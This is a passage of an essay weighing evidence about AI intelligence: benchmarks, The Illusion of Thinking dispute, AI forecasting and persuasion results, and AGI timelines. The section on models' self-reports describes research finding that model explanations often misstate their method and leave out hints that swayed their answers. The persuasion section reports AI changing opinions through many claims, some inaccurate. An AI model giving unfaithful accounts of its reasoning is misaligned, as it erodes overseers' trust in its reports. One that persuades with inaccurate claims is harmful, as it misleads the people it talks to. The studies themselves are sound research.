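Knowing how a machine works can still weaken the evidence of intelligence from its behaviour. A perfect exam result means less if the candidate had seen the questions, and a model may have seen them in training. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues more generally in a comment on Daily Nous that people attribute intelligence to one another partly because they have reason to think that others do something similar to what they do themselves. It is therefore relevant, and not prejudiced, to consider that a computer never grew up or went to school.

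However, Maudlin's standard is hard to apply because, as he concedes, people don't understand how they do it. Without that understanding, they can see that a model differs from a person but can't tell whether the difference matters.

He also argues that behaviour cannot define intelligence. A computer could converse sensibly by looking up replies in a table that listed every possible conversation, each with a reply somebody had written in advance, but it would not be intelligent. This is a counterexample to the definition, though behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. A table covering every 100-character message made from 26 letters and a space would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No such table can exist, so a machine that converses sensibly on any subject must be doing something other than looking up replies.

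In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer evidence that similar results can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers. This is a fault in the models and a reason not to infer too much from matching verdicts. But the researchers found it by examining more behaviour, so it supports more varied tests rather than Vannacci's view that behaviour cannot settle the matter.

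In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the American philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects defining intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks. He argues that such a definition is circular if cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a mere simulation could meet it, much as pyrite meets the definition of gold as a yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so he compares AI with stage magic, in which better tricks make the illusion more convincing but never produce real magic.

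Listing the tasks easily avoids the charge of circularity, although someone must then defend the list. The comparison with magic is harder to accept. People know that a conjuror has not sawn a woman in half because she walks away unharmed, but a valid proof from a model is a real proof, whatever went on inside the model. Feser can reply that the model produced it without understanding, but neurons, like computers, respond to the physical properties of signals. His argument needs a reason why brains can grasp meaning and computers cannot. That reason depends on his view that the human intellect is not wholly physical, so readers who reject that view have no reason to accept the comparison.

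### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define *performance* as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by copying the answers, or perform badly despite knowing the subject because she panics. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. For example, a speaker can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar of her language.

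People don't always judge humans and machines by the same standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of measuring animals against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how the same thing could happen with grammar, if researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with human-like competence but ignore the mistakes of human speakers.

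The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that fair comparisons should place people and machines under similar constraints. He and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier shown people pictures that cause image-recognition networks to make bizarre errors. When given the same limited choice of labels as the networks, people often picked the network's answer. If a network has no option to answer "a pattern of stripes", then calling such a pattern a school bus may be a less serious error than it seems.

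Unequal instructions can also create a gap between people's and machines' scores. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", in which "are" must agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. People did better than language models on the difficult cases, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

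A model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, and Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking this "auxiliary oversight". The form of the question may be the obstacle. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often assigned a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but did worse when asked which sentence was better. A model may also fail for lack of computation, since many models can solve some problems only if they write out intermediate steps. Or one process may interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers in a circle, like hours on a clock. It developed a general method while still relying on memorised answers, and did badly on new sums until the memorised answers had faded.

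This way of thinking can be used to excuse any failure, so each excuse needs to be tested. A dispute about letter puzzles shows why that is difficult. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *mno* change to? Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a programming tool, so the failure was not evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. But people also have to keep track of positions, and they can do it. Whether counting is part of the ability depends on what "reasoning by analogy" includes, so more experiments alone will not settle the dispute.

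Millière and Rathkopf also criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system can't be truly competent if its method differs from the human one. They argue that a system that adds in an unfamiliar way is still competent if its method also works for new sums.

### Mistaking fluency for ability

The opposite error is to credit machines with human abilities because their output looks human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and a circle move described a story of pursuit and conflict. Language is a much stronger cue than movement, because until recently almost everything that spoke fluently on many subjects was a person.

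A Turing test from March 2025 suggests that such impressions have little to do with ability. Judges held short text conversations with a person and a machine, and had to decide which was the person. Johnson reports that they chose the language model GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. This instruction did not improve the model's reasoning, but without it judges chose the model only 36% of the time.

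Fluency is good evidence of knowledge in people because the two usually go together. Researchers have to check whether the same is true of a model, as they do with scores on IQ tests.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that language models cannot really reason. The researchers tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their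 own agent is also present.

Shojaee and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles, using a program to check every move. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they were well under their length limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when they were given the method and only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest that its training data contained fewer examples of the river crossing.

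Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. Some of the river crossings were impossible, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions could exceed the limit on a model's output, which developers count in tokens (pieces of words). Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens. The table adds the chance of a perfect solution for a solver who gets each move right 99% of the time.

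| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the models could not write out the solution for 13 disks. But most had already failed by eight or nine disks, as Lawsen accepts. He thinks they stopped early to avoid a long answer, and cites one model's output that gave this reason. He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

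The last column suggests another, partial explanation, that a small, steady error rate can look like a collapse because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. But the models also seem to have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. On eight disks, the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves, which implies an error rate of about 2.5% a move. At that rate, a solver would complete the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better.

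In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the failures began at smaller sizes. They also defended the ban on writing programs by comparing it with a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The ban is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. But a model that fails may still be able to reason, because devising a method and executing it hundreds of times without a mistake are different abilities. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the program appears in many textbooks.

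Later tests supported each side in part. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer was not an obstacle, and they still failed at around eight disks. But they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave it the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated attempts. The model could evidently make each move, but it needed people to organise the task.

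Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so their results cannot show that the models reason worse than people do. Few people could dictate 255 moves without an error or a break, and nobody would conclude that a person who slipped on the fortieth was incapable of reasoning. The dispute also produced a small double standard. Lawsen had credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and when readers found a mistaken assumption in his first version, many blamed the model, although Lawsen said the assumption came from a human reviewer.

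### What models report about themselves

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but researchers at Anthropic traced its computation and found a different method. The mismatch is not surprising, because the model learned to add by predicting the results of sums and to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in that training rewarded it for making its explanation match its method.

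In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested AI models' explanations in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson had tested people's. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, so it was closer to thinking aloud than to a justification made up afterwards, but it still usually left out the hint that had influenced the answer.

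To find out whether models have any access to their internal states, Anthropic needed a state that it had set itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method:

1. Record the network's internal activity when it processes a word such as "ocean", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept.
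2. Add this pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it notices an injected thought.
3. Check whether the model reports one and names the right concept before it has written anything that could give the concept away.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything, then immediately added that the ocean remained calm. Its response resembled those of the students who named Tide after memorising "ocean–moon" and said they had thought of it because of its box.

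Another of these experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason. The model's judgment apparently depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text, and the researchers could mislead it by changing that state.

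A model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits a model with introspection only if it reports injections more often when they are present than when they are absent. To test separately whether the model can name the injected concept, the researchers begin its answer as if it had already noticed something. For 242 of 500 concepts, the model detected the injection in at least 32% of trials. A simple statistical formula using only the injected patterns accounted for 44% of the variation between concepts, so success depends partly on which patterns researchers choose.

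A model that denies detecting anything may still have detected something. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections, but signs of detection appeared inside the network and faded in its final layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It was still poor at naming the concepts. Its choices among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, compared with about 3.2 for perfect naming.

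Detecting an artificial disturbance is also very different from knowing why one gave an answer. The better test of that is Nisbett and Wilson's, which checks whether a model knows more about itself than an outside observer does. Results conflict. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same information about them did, but the advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked models about grammar and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

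*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 and earlier with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on questions that tested, among other things, how well they judge their own answers. The best model scored 66.8 overall, just ahead of the engineers' average of 66.7, but the median model scored 57.9, and most models were clearly weaker than people in metacognition and self-awareness. Comparing the best of 18 models with the average of 12 engineers favours the machines. It would be fairer to compare the best model with the best person, or a typical model with a typical person.

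People also give false explanations of their own behavior, so a model's false explanations do not prove that it lacks intelligence. But human confabulation does not show that models produce false explanations by the same process or that a model has experiences to report, and it is no reason to believe a particular explanation from a person or a model. It also does not make people and models equally reliable. People are often wrong about why they did something but usually know what they are attending to, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 missed most of the concepts that researchers placed in its own activity.

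## How claims about the limits of AI have fared

People can check a prediction about a specific task and date without agreeing on what intelligence is. Optimists and sceptics about AI both have a poor record on such predictions.

### Chess, radiology and "any work that a man can do"

In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". The New Atlantis quotes this forecast alongside one by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who expected the problem of creating AI to be largely solved "within a generation". Both forecasts were badly wrong. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge, after five minutes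 of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person. GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in 2025, about 25 years later than he expected.

Dreyfus mocked the chess forecast in 1965, pointing out that a ten-year-old had beaten one program and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Many readers took this for a prediction, but, as he later insisted, he was describing the programs of the time. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. His theory of chess has held up less well than his description. He thought that good players "zero in" on promising moves without counting through the alternatives, and he doubted that counting could make up for this, but Deep Blue later won by counting.

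In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. This was a natural mistake, because people who play chess well draw on judgement, memory and imagination, and it seemed that a machine would need them too.

Optimists have kept making mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, now employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and that Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. However, the number of radiologists employed doesn't measure AI's ability. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, a computer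 scientist at Princeton, observes that the continued demand for radiologists does not seem to come from any identified ability in which they outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case Hinton may have misjudged the role of radiologists more than AI's ability to read scans.

Some sceptical claims are hard to judge right or wrong. In a 2021 book reviewed in The New Atlantis, the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that AI cannot perform *abduction*, the leap to a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling observation, and that changing this would take a major scientific breakthrough. His examples range from Copernicus putting the Sun at the centre of the planets to an ordinary person recognising an azalea. Programs could already identify flowers in photographs when he wrote, but no program has yet overturned a science. Language models now routinely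 handle everyday cases in between, such as suggesting why a car won't start. When a claim covers such different achievements, its defenders can answer almost any result by pointing to a harder example.

### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made riskier predictions in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. At many others, they argue, people are already close to the limit, and the remaining errors are unavoidable because events are partly random. For example, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against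 their own self-interest.

People were well ahead at forecasting when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and they still seemed to be in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap then closed faster than that. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

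100 × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and *q* is the probability that the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which on such questions means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Between January and April 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

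Other claims that AI has caught up rest on weaker comparisons. Some come from backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting these because information about the outcome can leak into the model's research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses live questions and compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by such people, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have had two more years to improve. The benchmark also takes some questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or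 artificial, clearly beat that price. On those questions, parity may mean little more than that people and AI both do about as well as someone who copies the market.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the previous Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the rankings. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer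 to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

The Cup also differs from what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It mixes politics with questions about oil prices and disease outbreaks, and its human entrants compete alone and are not necessarily the best in the world. The contest between Metaculus's teams is closer to their prediction, and it ended in roughly a draw. A draw is consistent with the claim that AI will not *meaningfully outperform* people, and is what one would expect if both sides were near the limit of what anyone can foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the essay's empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, but it could plausibly be falsified soon, given how fast the gap shrank.

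Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged in November 2026 that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters at traditional forecasting questions. But the experts consulted for it thought that AI was still worse than top forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. No one has been able to test competent AI forecasters on questions that take years to resolve.

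The reversal also suggests that forecasters did not fully understand their own skill. Telling the Future reports that its author thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks AI has worse judgement, because it lacks the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But he now believes judgement matters less than he had supposed, since people often use it in place of research that would take them too long. An AI can do a week of that research in half an hour.

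### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare, and received bonuses for success. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved them by about 14 points. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

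The researchers then tried to close the gap. Debaters who practised against the AI, and saw what it would have written in their place, reached 9.7 points and still lost. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it replied with 294 words almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally effective.

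Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that, outside games like chess, people's slowness seldom matters. It evidently does in persuasion by text. But their prediction concerned acts against self-interest, and changing one's opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer to testing such acts, because participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

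The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already discounted such results. It discusses an earlier test in which people could give up £20 to charity, and objects that people often donate willingly. Giving up £1 is an even smaller sacrifice. AI has beaten trained people at persuasion by text, but this doesn't show that it can beat them at talking someone into real harm. An experiment that could show this would be hard to run ethically, so this half of the prediction is harder to disprove than it looks.

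The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up to the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### The AI effect

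People often stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine has it, a habit now called the AI effect. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed it by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition AI will always trail human intelligence, whatever machines achieve, so the claim that it will trail predicts nothing. A sceptic can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what would change their mind, as Narayanan and Kapoor did.

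Replacing a test is not always an evasion, though. Quanta Magazine mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they didn't know the answers, he usually failed. Hans had been responding to slight movements that his questioners did not know they were making. Pfungst's harder test was justified because the old one had not been measuring arithmetic.

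Narayanan and Kapoor defend new AI benchmarks in a similar way. They compare researchers to mountaineers who reach what looked like the summit and find a higher peak behind it. They think this is to be expected because it is hard to design a test that still makes sense for systems much better than today's. They cite the Turing test as an example. Researchers had assumed that a machine able to pass it could also automate many kinds of work, but language models can arguably pass it without being able to do so.

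People could use this defence to justify any new test, so it needs a condition. Anyone who replaces a test should be able to name an ability that the old test was supposed to predict, and a system that passed the test but lacked that ability. Chess meets this condition because Hofstadter expected a champion program to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

### The ARC-AGI series

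Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks have been through this cycle twice. The table shows the best AI results from soon after each version's release, and strong later results.

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

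The second version met the condition for a fair replacement. Its puzzles were of the same general kind as those in the first, and ordinary people could solve them. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% on the first version, but the reasoning models available when the second appeared scored in single digits. Success on the first version had therefore not shown a general ability to handle unfamiliar puzzles. The third version instead consists of small games without instructions. Players have to explore to find the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. People can solve every game.

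The test's designers do look for whatever AI cannot do yet. Chollet said as much in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Unlike Tesler's definition, this criterion could prove the sceptic wrong. Such tasks are also getting harder to find. AI took five years to get from 20% to 88% on the first version of the test, and under six months to get from 0.5% to 62.7% on the third.

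The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two scores from the same day for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its context, the text it can consider at one time. OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

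The lower score is better for ranking models, because every model gets the same help. The higher one is arguably better for comparing machines with people, because a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she has tried, and software that keeps track of a model's attempts gives it something similar. That argument would be weaker if the software had been tuned to these games and did little for other work. A score of 99.9% on a set of small games doesn't settle whether Astra is generally intelligent, just as 98% on the first version didn't settle it for Gemini.

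### Where systems stand against people

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, followed the same pattern as ARC. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and those errors may have caused some of the early failures. The score was a poor predictor of success on open problems, since the same model solved only two of Epoch's 68 unsolved Erdős problems within a fixed budget.

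OSWorld tests whether AI can use ordinary software such as spreadsheets and web browsers. When it appeared in 2024, people completed 72% of its tasks and the best model completed 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a revised version. But a typical task takes a person only about two minutes, so this result is weak evidence that a model can finish a long piece of office work unaided.

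The gap was wider in research, which has no answer sheet. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may favour their own way of answering it.

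The table summarises how AI compared with people on these and other tasks, using results published by December 2026.

| Task | AI's standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Ahead | Programs normally beat the best players |
| Research-level mathematics with known answers | Ahead of individuals | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which spans more fields than one mathematician masters |
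| Open mathematical problems | Disputed | Some famous solutions, but a low success rate in Epoch's controlled test |
| Changing opinions by text | Ahead | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Persuading people to harm themselves | Disputed | No direct test |
| Forecasting events a few months away | Level | Near-draw with professionals; first place in the Metaculus Cup |
| Conditional forecasting | Behind | Opinion of experts in November 2026 |
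| Unfamiliar games without instructions | Disputed | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Short tasks in ordinary software | Level | 75% on OSWorld, compared with 72% for people |
| Open-ended AI research | Behind | Kirgis and colleagues, two papers |
| Housework | Behind | 26% for the best system in a 2025 simulated contest |

AI tends to be ahead where a program can check the answer or where producing a lot of text quickly is an advantage. It tends to be behind where the work is physical or where nobody has specified what counts as a good result. The entries marked "behind" may soon be out of date, because the housework score is from 2025 and the research agents used models that their developers have since replaced.

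### How expert forecasts have moved

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which lends some support to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

More recently, forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would reach particular milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists in the relevant subjects did no better overall than people with strong forecasting records, and both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International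 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the people with strong forecasting records had given it 2.3%.

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress over shorter periods. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first thought events had proved this wrong, but after checking her wording she found the result more ambiguous.

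Sweeping forecasts have instead overestimated AI. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the following year. At the end of 2025, the best models still could not match ordinary people at learning a job over several months.

Forecasts of AGI itself have become earlier over the past decade, but not steadily. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected date had moved later by roughly as much time as had passed, despite AI's progress in between.

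The dates also depend heavily on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a more demanding one, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" used a much less demanding definition, based on performance in mathematics, physics and computer science examinations, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the question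 because they think passing examinations reveals very little about whether AI could replace the people who normally sit them.
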